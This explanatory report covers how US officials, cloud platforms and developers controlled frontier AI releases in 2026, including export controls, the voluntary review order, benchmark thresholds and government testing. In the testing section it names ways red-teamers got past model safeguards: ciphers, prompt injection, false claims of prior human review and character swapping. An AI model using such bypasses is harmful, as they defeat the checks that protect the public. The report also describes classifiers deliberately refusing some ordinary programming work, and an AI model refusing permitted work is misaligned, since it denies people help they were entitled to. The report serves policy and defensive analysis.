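# AI as national-security infrastructure: how governments, cloud providers and developers control the release of frontier models

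## Who controls a frontier model between training and use

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. A few companies, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, train these models and sell access to them to businesses, governments and the public. Until 2026, American developers decided when to release their models, although some let government testers examine them first. In June 2026, the White House asked OpenAI to release its next model, GPT-5.6, only to a small group of approved partners at first. This was the first time the US government had asked an American company to restrict a model before its launch, according to Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026). OpenAI complied, then released the model broadly on 9 July, according to Axios' *OpenAI releases GPT-5.6 and ChatGPT Work tool* (2026).

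The government's concern was computer security. In April Anthropic had announced Claude Mythos Preview, which its researchers used to find and exploit previously unknown flaws in every major operating system and web browser. Banks, hospitals and power grids run on that software. Someone with access to such a model can help repair the software or break into it, so the government as well as the seller became concerned with who could use the model.

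Four kinds of actor now influence that choice. The developer trains the model. A cloud platform, such as Amazon Bedrock, rents out the computers on which many customers use it. Software vendors (including, here, volunteers who work on free software) maintain the code in which the model finds flaws. The state tests, buys and sometimes restricts models, and has its own uses for the flaws.

### The developer and the weights

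Training produces the model weights, a very large set of numbers. Anyone with a copy of them and enough suitable computers can run the model for any purpose without asking the company that trained it. The developer must therefore first decide whether to release copies. If it publishes the weights, making the model open-weight, it cannot recall them. In *The End of the Foundation Model Era*, Grogan (2026) argues that a state that holds the weights controls the model on its own terms, because no supplier can take it away. Grogan also claimed, in March 2026, that open models had caught up with the best closed ones. Mythos Preview made that claim hard to defend a month later, at least for security work, but the argument about holding the weights does not depend on it.

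Anthropic keeps the weights of its Claude models and sells hosted access. Customers send requests to a data centre, where the model runs, and receive only its answers. This means that, for as long as the service runs, the developer can refuse a customer, set terms of use, tighten the safeguards overnight or switch the model off.

A developer can also sell one model with two levels of safeguards. On 9 June 2026 Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public and Claude Mythos 5 to a small group of security defenders and infrastructure providers. Both use the same underlying model, but Mythos 5 has some of the safeguards lifted. Anthropic did the same with its next releases, offering Fable 5.1 to everyone and Mythos 5.1 to vetted partners, according to Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026).

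When a customer asks Fable 5 to look for security holes in a program, safety classifiers check the exchange as it happens. These are smaller AI systems that detect harmful requests and answers. If they flag the exchange, Claude Opus 4.8, an older and weaker model, answers instead and the customer gets a notice. Anthropic said this happens in under 5 per cent of sessions.

Classifiers let some dangerous requests through and block some harmless ones. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the company deliberately accepted more of the second error. Anthropic set the classifiers to block a "safety margin" of requests that are probably harmless, and made this margin wider for Fable 5 than for any earlier model. As a result, programmers have some of their ordinary work refused.

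The margin matters because of jailbreaks, which are ways of prompting a model that get past its safeguards. A minor jailbreak gains the attacker little, because it only gets an answer to something inside the margin. A narrow harmful jailbreak unlocks a particular dangerous behaviour, and a universal one unlocks a whole class of them. Before Fable 5 launched, outside testers working for a bounty spent more than 1,000 hours on it without finding a universal jailbreak, though Anthropic disclosed that the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), the British government's testing body, had made progress towards one in a brief trial. Anthropic thinks complete protection is probably impossible for any model. A developer therefore has imperfect control over individual requests to a hosted model, and close to total control only over whether the model is available at all.

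### The cloud platform

Many customers never use the developer's own service. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) gave selected defenders access to Mythos Preview, which they could use directly or through Amazon Bedrock, Google Cloud's Vertex AI or Microsoft Foundry.

On Bedrock, the developer delivers its model to AWS, Amazon's cloud business, which keeps it in accounts owned and operated by AWS staff. Developers have no access to those accounts, according to AWS. In a second arrangement, called Claude Platform on AWS, Anthropic runs the service and Amazon handles login and billing. AWS offered Fable 5 both ways at launch (AWS, 2026). The choice of arrangement determines which company's engineers can turn the model off, though a buyer might hardly notice the difference.

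The platform also decides who holds an account and which models that account can see. AWS's *Claude Mythos Preview* lists the model only as a "gated research preview". AWS's *Amazon Bedrock abuse detection* says that AWS may run automated checks for breaches of its own terms or the developer's. AWS does not automatically show the developer what customers type. Anthropic wanted to see it because some misuse becomes visible only across many exchanges, so it made 30 days of data retention a condition of using Fable 5 on every platform. AWS warned customers that accepting this condition would send their data outside AWS's security boundary.

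On 12 June, the US government sent its export-control order to Anthropic, which then asked AWS to revoke access for all users, as InfoQ (2026) reported. Anthropic's engineers could not access the accounts to remove the Bedrock copy themselves, so the company had to rely on its contract and on Amazon's wish to obey the law.

### Flaws, exploits and the software vendor

An exploit is code or data that uses a flaw to make a program do something its owner does not want, such as crash, leak files or run an attacker's commands. A zero-day is a flaw that has no fix when it becomes known or when attackers use it. *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) uses the term more narrowly, for previously undiscovered flaws.

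The researchers put a program and its source code in an isolated computing environment, gave the model a paragraph essentially asking it to find a vulnerability, and left it to read the code and test possible flaws by running the program. One search covered OpenBSD, an operating system with a reputation for security. When two computers exchange data, the receiver reports which stretches have arrived, and the sender keeps a list of the gaps. OpenBSD checked that the end of each reported stretch was plausible but did not check the start. An attacker could send a start value roughly two billion away from any real one, causing the arithmetic to overflow and two conditions that should never hold together to both come out true. The system then deletes the only entry in its list, tries to attach a new entry to the deleted one, and crashes. A thousand runs, costing under $20,000 in total, turned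 up this 27-year-old flaw and several dozen other findings.

That explanation covers most of what an attacker needs (a packet with an absurd start value) and the fix the maintainers needed (one added line that ignores such packets). Willison (2026), in *Anthropic's Project Glasswing—restricting Claude Mythos to security researchers—sounds necessary to me*, found that line in OpenBSD's public records, next to code from 27 years earlier and with a repair notice dated 25 March 2026. This check is useful because most of the evidence about Mythos Preview comes from Anthropic, which sells the model and cannot publish details of flaws that haven't been fixed.

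The model had changed most in the next step, turning a harder flaw into a working attack. Carlini and colleagues had earlier given Anthropic's previous model, Opus 4.6, a set of flaws in the Firefox browser, and it produced working exploits twice in several hundred attempts. When they repeated the experiment with Mythos Preview, it produced 181. They had not trained it for this, and by their account the skill came with general gains in coding, reasoning and working unsupervised, which also made the model better at writing repairs. Some of Anthropic's engineers with no security training asked the model for an attack in the evening and had one by morning.

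If skill at finding software flaws comes with general coding ability, a developer cannot easily remove that skill and sell the rest. The developer can filter requests, but a request to find flaws in a program reads much the same whether it comes from the program's owner or from a thief. Restricted release avoids this problem by supplying the model only to selected organisations, which later sections call trusted partners. Since 6 October, Anthropic has sorted security professionals who apply for access into three tiers.

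Flaws remain unrepaired until the vendor changes its code, which the other parties mostly cannot do. The vendor has no say over the model's release and cannot stop a stranger from using the model to search that code for flaws. By 7 April, the day of the announcement, maintainers had fully patched fewer than 1 per cent of the potential vulnerabilities that Anthropic had found. Part of the delay was Anthropic's choice, because it had people check the most serious reports before sending them to avoid overwhelming maintainers, who were already busy. Daniel Stenberg, who maintains the widely used program curl, described a "plain security report tsunami" in remarks that Willison collected, and said many of the reports were really good.

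A published patch also shows attackers where the flaw was, and every machine remains vulnerable until its owner installs the patch. Xiao, Abbott and colleagues (2026) argue in *Measuring LLMs' impact on N-day exploits* that such known flaws, called N-days, are in some ways more dangerous than zero-days for this reason. Carlini and colleagues expect defenders to benefit more in the end, as they did with fuzzers, which feed programs random input to make them fail, but they concede that attackers could gain first. How long any such advantage lasts depends on how quickly vendors and their customers fix the flaws.

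One company can hold several of these positions. Amazon sells access to Anthropic's models, has invested $8 billion in Anthropic by Grogan's count, and joined Project Glasswing to secure its own software. Amazon researchers also wrote the report of a Fable 5 jailbreak that preceded the June export controls.

### The state

The US government tests frontier models mainly through the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Department of Commerce. CAISI has had agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI since August 2024 and announced others with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI in May 2026, as MeriTalk reported. Developers may provide models with safeguards reduced or removed, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Center for AI Standards and Innovation signed frontier AI national security testing*, so that testers can see capabilities that classifiers would otherwise block. This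 testing does not give CAISI the power to veto a release. President Trump's *Executive Order 14409* (2026), printed in the Federal Register, invites developers to submit their most cyber-capable models for early review, but includes a clause stating that it should not be read as authorizing mandatory licensing.

Ten days after signing that order, the government turned to export controls, which are legal limits on giving technology to foreigners, including those inside the country. It could therefore stop Fable 5 under one power while its review scheme under another remained voluntary. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a briefing for US lawmakers, suggests that Congress consider how using export controls affects companies' willingness to join the voluntary scheme.

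The state can also use its power as a large customer to punish a developer. Early in 2026 the Pentagon declared Anthropic a supply-chain risk, a finding that a supplier's products endanger government systems. This "effectively blacklisted" the company, according to Axios' *New frontier of AI forces Trump's heavy hand*. Anthropic went to court on 9 March. By May the White House was drafting guidance that would let agencies adopt the company's new models despite the finding.

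Intelligence services break into foreign computers, and a zero-day (a flaw the vendor does not know about) is a good way in. The National Security Agency (NSA) does this work and also defends American systems, and under the June order its director decides which models qualify for early review. The Congressional Research Service describes the review period as time for agencies to probe models for offensive as well as defensive uses. An agency that learns of a zero-day this way has reason to report it so that the vendor can fix it, but also has reason to keep it secret for use against foreign systems.

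### Three meanings of "infrastructure"

People who call frontier models infrastructure may be making any of three claims, each of which needs different evidence: that others depend on the models, that somebody can cut off access at a single point, or that the law puts the models in a category that carries duties.

Customers depend on frontier models, but it is hard to measure how much. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic objected to the recall of a model "deployed to hundreds of millions of people". Yet Fable 5 had been on sale for only three days, and Anthropic's other models kept running, so customers who lost the best model used the next best. This was much less serious than losing electricity, though losing all hosted models at once would be more serious.

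The second meaning fits closed, hosted models well. The June order barred only foreign nationals, but Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it cut off everyone. Sobhan (2026), in *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*, reports that some European lawmakers called this American power a "kill switch". Open-weight models have no such switch, and the government has not tried to build one. The review framework it completed in August leaves out open models, according to people cited in Axios' *Scoop* (2026).

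The legal meaning of "critical infrastructure" does not yet fit frontier models, at least in the federal order. The order uses the term for operators such as rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities, which are to receive help from the models. It does not require any developer to keep a model running for them. Anthropic did accept obligations to the government, including reporting malicious activity, in exchange for the end of the export controls, and Sobhan notes that the Commerce Department can reimpose those controls if the company falls short. These terms bind one company by agreement, and another letter can change them. The August framework might contain more general terms, but the White House has declined to publish it, as Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026) reported.

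### The events of 2026 in order

- 9 March: Anthropic challenges its supply-chain risk designation in court.
- 7 April: Anthropic announces Claude Mythos Preview and Project Glasswing.
- 5 May: CAISI signs testing agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI.
- 2 June: President Trump signs Executive Order 14409.
- 9 June: Anthropic releases Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5.
- 12 June: The US government imposes export controls on both models, and Anthropic suspends them.
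- 25 June: News breaks that the White House has asked OpenAI to limit the release of GPT-5.6.
- 26 June: The government approves renewed access to Mythos 5 for a set of US organisations.
- 30 June: The Commerce Department lifts the export controls.
- 1 July: Fable 5 returns to users worldwide.
- 9 July: OpenAI releases GPT-5.6 broadly.
- 3 August: The White House announces that its voluntary review framework is complete.
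- 4 August: White House staff go through the framework with companies.
- 6 October: Anthropic opens its three-tier access programme for security professionals.

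## Deciding which models the government should review

A government that wants to examine AI models before release must decide which ones to examine. If its test is too broad, reviewers face a queue of harmless models and developers lose weeks of sales, but if it is too narrow, a dangerous model can go on sale unexamined. Section 3 of Executive Order 14409 leaves most of this decision to officials, who were to work out the test in secret.

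### Section 3, clause by clause

The order, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), gave the job to the Treasury, the NSA and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which defends civilian federal networks. It gave them 60 days, until 1 August, and required them to consult White House and Commerce Department officials.

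Clause (a) directs them to build a "classified benchmarking process", meaning secret tests of a model's cyber capabilities, and to set the threshold at which a model becomes a covered frontier model. The order does not specify the tests or the threshold score. The threshold is based only on cyber capability, so a model that was poor at hacking but could help someone design a pathogen would not be covered.

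The NSA's director makes the determination after consulting other officials, but the order does not require their agreement. The order does not make clear whether the director only applies the threshold or also has final authority to set it. The law firm Ropes & Gray called it significant that an intelligence agency has this role rather than a civilian standards body such as the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which includes CAISI.

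Clause (b) describes the voluntary part, in which a developer can ask the government whether a model still in development qualifies. If it does, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before the planned release to "other trusted partners", and can work with officials to choose those partners. Press accounts often shorten this to 30 days before public release. The order sets no limit on how long the model may then stay with the partners, so a developer planning a launch has to allow for both periods. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 spent 13 days with partners, from 26 June to 9 July.

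Clause (c) disclaims mandatory licensing, but only for Section 3. It leaves other powers, including export controls, unchanged. A later section discusses whether the scheme works as a licence despite the disclaimer.

Ropes & Gray noted that because the criteria are classified, a developer may not know beforehand whether its model meets them. The developer can ask, but to get a useful answer it would presumably have to let the government test the unreleased model. A foreign developer would therefore be giving its model to an American intelligence agency, which its own government may not like.

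### How ninety days became thirty

The White House showed companies a draft in the week of 18 May. The leaked text already included the classified benchmark, the NSA director's role and the disclaimer (PPC Land, 2026). Section 3 differed mainly in its review window, which ran for up to 90 days.

President Trump was due to sign on Thursday 21 May. The law scholars Frazier and Rozenshtein (2026) report in *AI Governance by Phone Call* that the White House called off the ceremony about three hours beforehand, when some invited executives were already flying to Washington. David Sacks, a former White House AI adviser, had phoned Trump that morning. He reportedly warned that voluntary review could turn into licensing and give China the lead. SiliconANGLE (2026), relaying a Politico report, also listed Elon Musk and Mark Zuckerberg among the opponents and OpenAI among the supporters.

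Some objections concerned the design. Axios' *Anti-"doomer" feedback derails Trump's AI executive order* (2026) reported doubts about which models would be included, and about whether a company could share a model with allied governments that wanted to run their own tests during the 90 days it was on loan to the US government.

The 90-day window would also have strained the reviewers. Frazier and Rozenshtein cite Neil Chilson of the Abundance Institute, a think tank, who pointed to a recent three-month period in which six models came out. At that pace, officials would have about six models under review at any time, compared with two under a 30-day window. Frazier and Rozenshtein accepted that a participating company would release its models later than a rival that stayed out, but thought the delay was justified given how serious the cyber threat from frontier models is. They also warned that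 if the order were dropped, officials would still get access, but through back channels and without stable rules.

Trump approved the order on the evening of Monday 1 June because he felt that enough of the industry supported the shorter window of 30 days, according to *This Is How Trump Finally Signed the AI Executive Order*, an article reposted by the University of Georgia. He signed it without a ceremony. Fortune (2026) quoted a White House post that said, "We are NOT conducting oversight of all new models".

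### Compute, capability, revenue or the developer's judgement

The order selects models by measured capability, whereas the previous US approach used training compute, the number of arithmetic operations that go into training a model. Under President Biden's 2023 order, which Trump rescinded in January 2025, developers had to report models above 10^26 operations. A compute threshold is convenient because developers can estimate the figure before training starts, without testing the model. But it doesn't measure how well a model can hack, which is what officials want to know.

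It is uncertain how closely compute tracks a model's skill at cyberattacks. Carlini and colleagues report that Mythos Preview's skill at attacks came with general improvement, which supports using compute as a rough guide. But the Chinese company Z.ai trained GLM-5.3 specifically to find vulnerabilities by letting it practise cyber tasks. The model scored 84.5 per cent on CyberGym, a test of finding known flaws, ahead of Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). That kind of practice might add very little to a model's compute count.

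*Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight* (NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, 2026) argues for measuring capability directly and calls a government benchmark a sturdier foundation than Biden's order. But somebody must run the tests, usually after the developer has paid for the training, and the result depends on which tests they run.

State laws base their thresholds on company size. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act put their main duties on frontier developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. In July 2025, Anthropic proposed a lower threshold of $100 million in annual revenue, or $1 billion in spending on research or capital, according to PPC Land. Such thresholds spare start-ups, but a small company can make a strong model. Z.ai had revenue of $105 million in 2025, according to CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), which judged GLM-5.2 probably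 the most capable open-weight model at its release in June. Z.ai's revenue has doubled every year since 2022, and at that rate it would not pass $500 million until 2028.

*Letter to White House Guidance on Oversight of AI Models* (2026), from the Washington policy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, recommends reviewing developers because a system's abilities come from the combination of the model, the computing power it uses and its scaffolding (the software that gives a model tools and feeds the results back to it). This is a better reason to single out developers than their revenue. A model that seemed harmless under review could become dangerous a month later, when its developer builds better scaffolding. Reviewing the developer covers that change, but it also brings in many products that need no attention.

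The remaining option is to trust the developer's own judgement. Anthropic restricted Mythos Preview in April, before any federal threshold existed, and Google said in July that it had given the government its 3.5 Flash Cyber model before release. Developers know their models earliest and best, but they also earn money from releasing them. Although the US scheme has a classified process, it still relies on developers' judgement, because officials review a model only if its developer offers it. The Congressional Research Service warned that the scheme could have gaps if major developers declined to take part.

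### Where a line on ExploitBench would fall

The NSA's benchmark is secret, but CAISI publishes scores on a public one, ExploitBench, which show how a threshold works in practice. Researchers at Carnegie Mellon University built the test from 41 flaws in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs JavaScript. For each flaw, the model receives a vulnerable copy of V8 and the patch that fixes it, then builds the most powerful attack it can. The test checks for 16 achievements, from causing a crash to running any command the attacker chooses. CAISI reports the percentage of these achievements that the model reached across all the flaws.

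The table applies two possible lines to CAISI's scores. Its last column gives results on CTF-Archive, a set of 285 hacking puzzles.

| Model | ExploitBench score | Line at 50 | Line at 40 | CTF-Archive score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview | 57.2 ± 1.1 | Covered | Covered | 65.6 ± 2.8 |
| GPT-5.5 | 40.7 ± 1.1 | Not covered | Covered | 70.5 ± 2.7 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 38.1 ± 1.1 | Not covered | Not covered | 48.4 ± 3.0 |
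| GLM-5.2 | 21.4 ± 0.9 | Not covered | Not covered | 39.3 ± 2.9 |

With a threshold of 50, only Mythos Preview would be reviewed, and the threshold falls in a wide gap between scores, so small measurement errors would not change which models qualify. A threshold of 40 would also include GPT-5.5, but only by 0.7 points, which is less than the margin of error. Opus 4.8 would fall 1.9 points short. The government would then review OpenAI's GPT-5.5 but not Anthropic's Opus 4.8, because of a difference that a slightly different test might reverse.

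Other runs of the same benchmark reverse that result. The Decoder reported that on the benchmark's own leaderboard, Mythos Preview averaged 9.90 of the 16 achievements (about 62 per cent) and GPT-5.5 averaged 5.51 (about 34 per cent). That would put GPT-5.5 well below 40 per cent. People occasionally gave the models hints in those runs. Without hints, and using OpenAI's Codex software, GPT-5.5 averaged 4.30, or about 27 per cent. A threshold therefore has to specify the tools, hints and computing budget as well as the score.

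The choice of benchmark matters just as much. GPT-5.5 scored higher than Mythos Preview on CTF-Archive, although their margins of error overlap, so a threshold of 70 on that benchmark would catch GPT-5.5 and miss Mythos Preview. Benchmarks also become less useful as models approach the maximum score. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, found that this had happened with many of the benchmarks first used to compare these two models, which hid how much better Mythos Preview was at writing exploits. If the NSA keeps using an old benchmark, it could become unable to distinguish a strong model from an exceptional one.

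CAISI measured capability with the American developers' system-level safeguards switched off. Fable 5 and Mythos 5 share an underlying model, so they should score about the same when tested this way, even though Fable 5's customers can use much less of its ability. This seems the right way to decide whether a model needs review, because safeguards can fail and the review is the time to find out how well they work.

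A fixed threshold covers more models as they improve. LLM Stats, a site that collects benchmark results, listed Fable 5 at 78 per cent in June, though that score did not come from CAISI's run. Open-weight models are improving too. In July, *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reported scores of 32 per cent for Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, and 24 per cent for GLM-5.2. Another eight-point gain would bring a downloadable model to 40 per cent. In August, Z.ai ranked GLM-5.3 behind only Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol among the models it tested on ExploitBench.

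A threshold of 40 would eventually cover ordinary commercial models that are no better at hacking than models anyone can download. Reviewing those would protect nobody. Officials could keep the workload manageable by raising the threshold or by reviewing only models near the current best, but GPT-5.5 remained just as good at attacking browsers after a stronger model appeared. The sound reasons to stop reviewing models at an older level of capability are that defenders have caught up with it or that attackers can already get it elsewhere.

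Officials could also base the threshold on a particular achievement instead of an average score. Anthropic analysed its own models' ExploitBench results and found that capability rises in steps. Every language model could trigger the flaws, but breaking out of the V8 sandbox, a barrier meant to contain an attack, was much harder. On the leaderboard, Mythos Preview ran arbitrary code on 21 of the 41 flaws and GPT-5.5 on two. Kimi K3 did so on none in the government test, although its average of 32 per cent looks fairly close to GPT-5.5's. A rule covering any model that takes full control in this way in at least a quarter of the tasks would include Mythos Preview and exclude the other two, and it would target the ability that officials fear.

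A threshold based on browser exploits could still miss a model that endangers a rural hospital. UK AISI and CAISI also set Kimi K3 to attack a simulated company network that had no active defenders, and it completed all 32 steps in one of ten attempts. The hospital's computers may resemble that network more than they resemble Chrome.

### What the August framework covers

The framework that the White House completed in August defines a covered model as one that is closed-source, has state-of-the-art capabilities and presents national security risks, according to people who described it to Axios. *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren't happy* (Nolan, 2026) cites a person familiar with the briefing who said that neither "state-of-the-art" nor "national-security risk" is clearly defined. The classified benchmark may include a numerical cutoff, but outsiders cannot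 tell.

*Coleman's AI Policy Update (August 3–7, 2026)* (Coleman, 2026) reported that Google, Anthropic and OpenAI were reviewing a draft by late July. Accounts of the wider meeting on 4 August differ. *'Baffling': White House won't publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (Forlini, 2026) listed Meta, Nvidia, Microsoft, OpenAI, Anthropic and "a variety of smaller companies". Nolan's source said only a handful of companies were in the room when officials discussed the framework.

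Officials reportedly told companies to submit models as close to launch-ready as possible. This reduces the risk of judging a model by a weaker, earlier version, to which Epoch AI attributes some of the early doubts about Mythos Preview. It also leaves the developer little time to fix whatever reviewers find. During the review, the model would stay in a high-security environment with detailed access logs and limits on employees' access. Nolan understood these limits to apply to the developer's own employees, who might otherwise be using the unreleased model for their work. Campus Technology's *White House Intros Classified Cybersecurity Review for Frontier AI Models* (2026) reported that the White House was still deciding what NIST and CISA would do in the evaluations.

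The exclusion of open models is the hardest part to defend on security grounds. Nobody can recall published weights, so a review before release is worth more for an open model than for a hosted one. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, a think tank, told Axios (*What Trump's AI framework means for China*, 2026) that the best open models and the best Chinese models overlap heavily. Chinese companies may have little reason to volunteer for review, and the Commerce Department had considered trade restrictions against them instead. Government testers can still act without the framework. UK AISI and CAISI published their findings on Kimi K3 on 23 July, four days before Moonshot's planned deadline for releasing the weights. They could warn people about the model, but Moonshot did not need their approval to release it.

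CBS News (2026) reported that the framework was still unpublished on 10 September, and Conner (2026) reported the same on 13 October in *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI*, an analysis for the legal publication Lawfare. Conner's open questions included which models the framework covers, who has access to it and whether it stops developers from sharing models with foreign governments. The last question dates from the May draft. There is no public record of a revision since August, though officials could change a private document without disclosing it.

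### The dispute over secrecy

Smaller developers fear that customers will treat review as a government seal of approval. Nolan reported that some companies working with open weights do not know whether they could submit a model, and that some think exclusion could push buyers towards "government-approved" closed models. However, excluded companies can release their models without waiting up to 30 days. The commercial harm is so far a prediction, but these companies have not read the rules and so cannot plan for them.

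On 9 September, 28 organisations, ranging from the free-market Americans for Prosperity to the consumer group Public Citizen, asked Trump to publish the framework. In Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026), they argued that sharing the rules only with the largest companies could entrench those companies' models and let the companies capture their regulator. They also wanted Congress to see the framework before writing its own law.

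The Center for American Progress's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, also by Conner, argues that without public rules, an administration could show favouritism. It could name one political party's national committee as a trusted partner before an election and leave out the other's, or hold back one company's model while approving a competitor's. Conner does not allege that either has happened. Conner accepts that a president may need power to restrict a dangerous model temporarily, provided it comes with disclosure and court review.

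The administration has not publicly explained the secrecy. Forlini could not determine whether the reason was national security or a wish to avoid comment from outside experts. The most likely security argument is that published cyber benchmarks would help attackers. The test tasks might include software flaws that vendors have not fixed or reveal methods that the NSA itself uses, and criminals could use the scores to decide which model to try first. Developers could also train their models on published tasks, which would make the scores meaningless. CAISI keeps some of its own tests private. On a software-engineering test that it built, it found GLM-5.2 significantly weaker than Opus 4.6, although Z.ai had advertised coding ability above that of Opus 4.7.

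This is a good argument for hiding the tasks. It is a weaker argument for hiding scores, because CAISI already publishes scores, including Mythos Preview's, on a public benchmark built from patched flaws. It also gives little reason to hide the threshold. A developer that knew the threshold could adjust a model to score just below it, but the review is voluntary, so a developer that wants to avoid it can decline to take part.

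Attackers would learn even less from the procedure: which agencies take part, how long they have, who sees the results and how a developer can object. The executive order classifies the benchmarking process but does not call for the framework to be classified. In its letter, the coalition accepts that the government may withhold some portions for confidentiality or national security. The White House could meet most of the coalition's request by publishing the procedure and the general kind of test while keeping the tasks secret.

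## Testing a model before release

Government testers measure what an unreleased model can do without safeguards. They also test the safeguards by measuring how much effort a customer would need to get dangerous help from the version intended for sale. They need both results because whether a model that hacks well is safe to sell may depend on how strong its safeguards are.

### What the developer hands over

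Testers can run some safeguard tests from an ordinary customer account, but to measure a model's capability they need a version with the safeguards reduced or switched off. Access to the safeguards themselves also helps with safeguard tests. Anthropic and OpenAI gave UK AISI and CAISI access to classifiers that the public could not use, according to Charnock, Mehta Moreno and colleagues (2026), in *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* Government red-teamers, who act as attackers, found universal jailbreaks, ways to hide requests in ciphers, and openings for prompt injection, in which an attacker plants instructions in material that the model reads. The companies used these findings to strengthen their safeguards. In other work with Anthropic, testers got past the safeguards by claiming that a human review had already happened, or by swapping characters.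 Anthropic patched both weaknesses, according to SecureWorld's *Major U.S. AI Labs Now Subject to Pre-Release Government Security Reviews* (2026).

Testers need help from the developer's staff, since an outsider may not be able to tell a weak model from a badly configured one. When the non-profit evaluator METR reviewed Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by its models, the company shared internal documents and answered written and spoken questions.

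A hosted model can stay on the developer's computers while it attacks a simulated network on government computers. This protects the weights, but in a classified test the secret tasks would pass through the developer's machines. That may be why the August framework reportedly calls for a high-security environment with access logs. Hosting can also limit testing. UK AISI and CAISI ran only some of their cyber tests on Kimi K3 because of how it was hosted.

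Since CAISI has no veto, a developer that gets a bad result can fix the problem and ask for another test, sell the model to fewer customers, or release it anyway. The fixes to Anthropic's and OpenAI's safeguards are the best public evidence that government testing changes products. CAISI had completed more than 40 assessments by May 2026, but SecureWorld argued that the agency's credibility would depend on whether those assessments changed what companies release. Outsiders can rarely check this, because a developer has little reason to announce that a test delayed its model.

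### CAISI's agreements and its unsettled leadership

The Biden administration set up CAISI in 2023 as the AI Safety Institute. It signed its first two testing agreements, with Anthropic and OpenAI, in 2024. The Trump administration renamed the institute in 2025 and was expected to shift its focus from safety to speeding up AI, but the testing continued.

On 5 May 2026 the Commerce Department announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, which brought the number of companies with agreements to five. Meta was not among them. The department had also renegotiated the two older agreements to reflect the Commerce secretary's directives and President Trump's AI action plan, according to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety*. The agreements cover testing before release, further assessment afterwards and joint research.

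All five take part voluntarily, and CAISI has no permanent basis in law. It has also struggled to keep a director. In April, the White House pushed out Collin Burns, a former Anthropic and OpenAI researcher, after four days in the job. Officials had objected to Burns's ties to Anthropic, which was in a dispute with the administration. Chris Fall took over, then resigned in July. Khanna (2026), the senior Democrat on the House committee on China, complained to the Commerce secretary in August that the centre had only an acting director, Arvind Raman, who also ran NIST.

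The US centre for AI safety still had no permanent leader in November, according to an Associated Press story carried as ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026). By then it had become the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, or CAISSI. Its officials had recently been told to report informally to a White House office, according to PBS News' version, *Staff at U.S. center for AI safety* (2026). Companies show the centre unreleased products, so a developer in a political dispute with the White House, as Anthropic was, might hesitate to give the centre's testers a list of its model's weaknesses.

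### The NSA's growing part

Executive Order 14409 gave the NSA a leading role in the secret tests that decide which models qualify for early review. Nearly three months later, in late August, the agency's deputy director said it wanted access to "all" AI models but did not name the companies taking part (DiMolfetta, 2026, *NSA wants access to 'all' AI models, top official says*).

The NSA is qualified to test models before release because its staff know how real intrusions happen and which defences stop them, and much of that knowledge is secret. In 2024, UK AISI similarly argued for government testing on the grounds that state bodies can bring national-security expertise that other evaluators lack.

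Senator Ted Budd, a Republican, wrote in a June letter that the order lets the NSA's director decide when to share assessments with developers and researchers (Office of Senator Ted Budd, *Budd Calls for CAISI to Resume Publishing Research on Frontier AI Models*, 2026). If he is right, a company could learn that its model had crossed the threshold without learning what the model had done, and would then have trouble fixing it.

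In December the NSA's influence over developers came into dispute. *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (VandeHei, 2026) described an effort connected with alarm over encryption and likened it to "a secret regulatory regime". Two days later the agency denied that it was slowing AI. According to *NSA says it isn't slowing AI* (Barrett, 2026), it was responding to reports that it had asked companies to pause research into breaking the encryption that protects online banking and private messages. If the NSA did make that request, companies may have found it hard to refuse, because the agency also helps to judge their models.

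### What UK AISI found in Mythos Preview

UK AISI has published the most detailed results on Mythos Preview of any government body. It first set the model capture-the-flag exercises, in which a model must break into a target system and retrieve a hidden "flag". Mythos Preview solved 73 per cent of the expert-level exercises, according to UK AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*. No model could solve any of the expert-level exercises before April 2025.

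Each of these exercises tests a particular skill, but a real intrusion can take dozens of steps across many machines. UK AISI therefore built The Last Ones, a simulated company network of about 20 computers. The attacker starts with access to the network and must complete 32 steps, from exploring it to taking it over. UK AISI estimates that this would take a human expert 20 hours. Mythos Preview was the first model to complete all 32 steps, which it did in 3 of 10 attempts. It completed 22 steps on average, while the next best model, Opus 4.6, completed 16.

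Three finishes in ten attempts give only a rough estimate of how often the model would finish The Last Ones. If its chance of finishing is the same each time, the 95 per cent confidence range for that chance is roughly 7 to 65 per cent. If the chance were below that range, the model would finish three or more times out of ten less than 2.5 per cent of the time. If it were above the range, three or fewer finishes would be just as unlikely. The range could be wrong for another network.

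Even at the low end, with a 7 per cent chance of success per attempt, an attacker who tried ten times would have roughly even odds of succeeding at least once. But this assumes that nobody notices the failures. The network in The Last Ones had no active defenders or defensive tools, and the model was not penalised for actions that would set off an alarm. A company with a competent security team might detect the first clumsy attempt and block any more.

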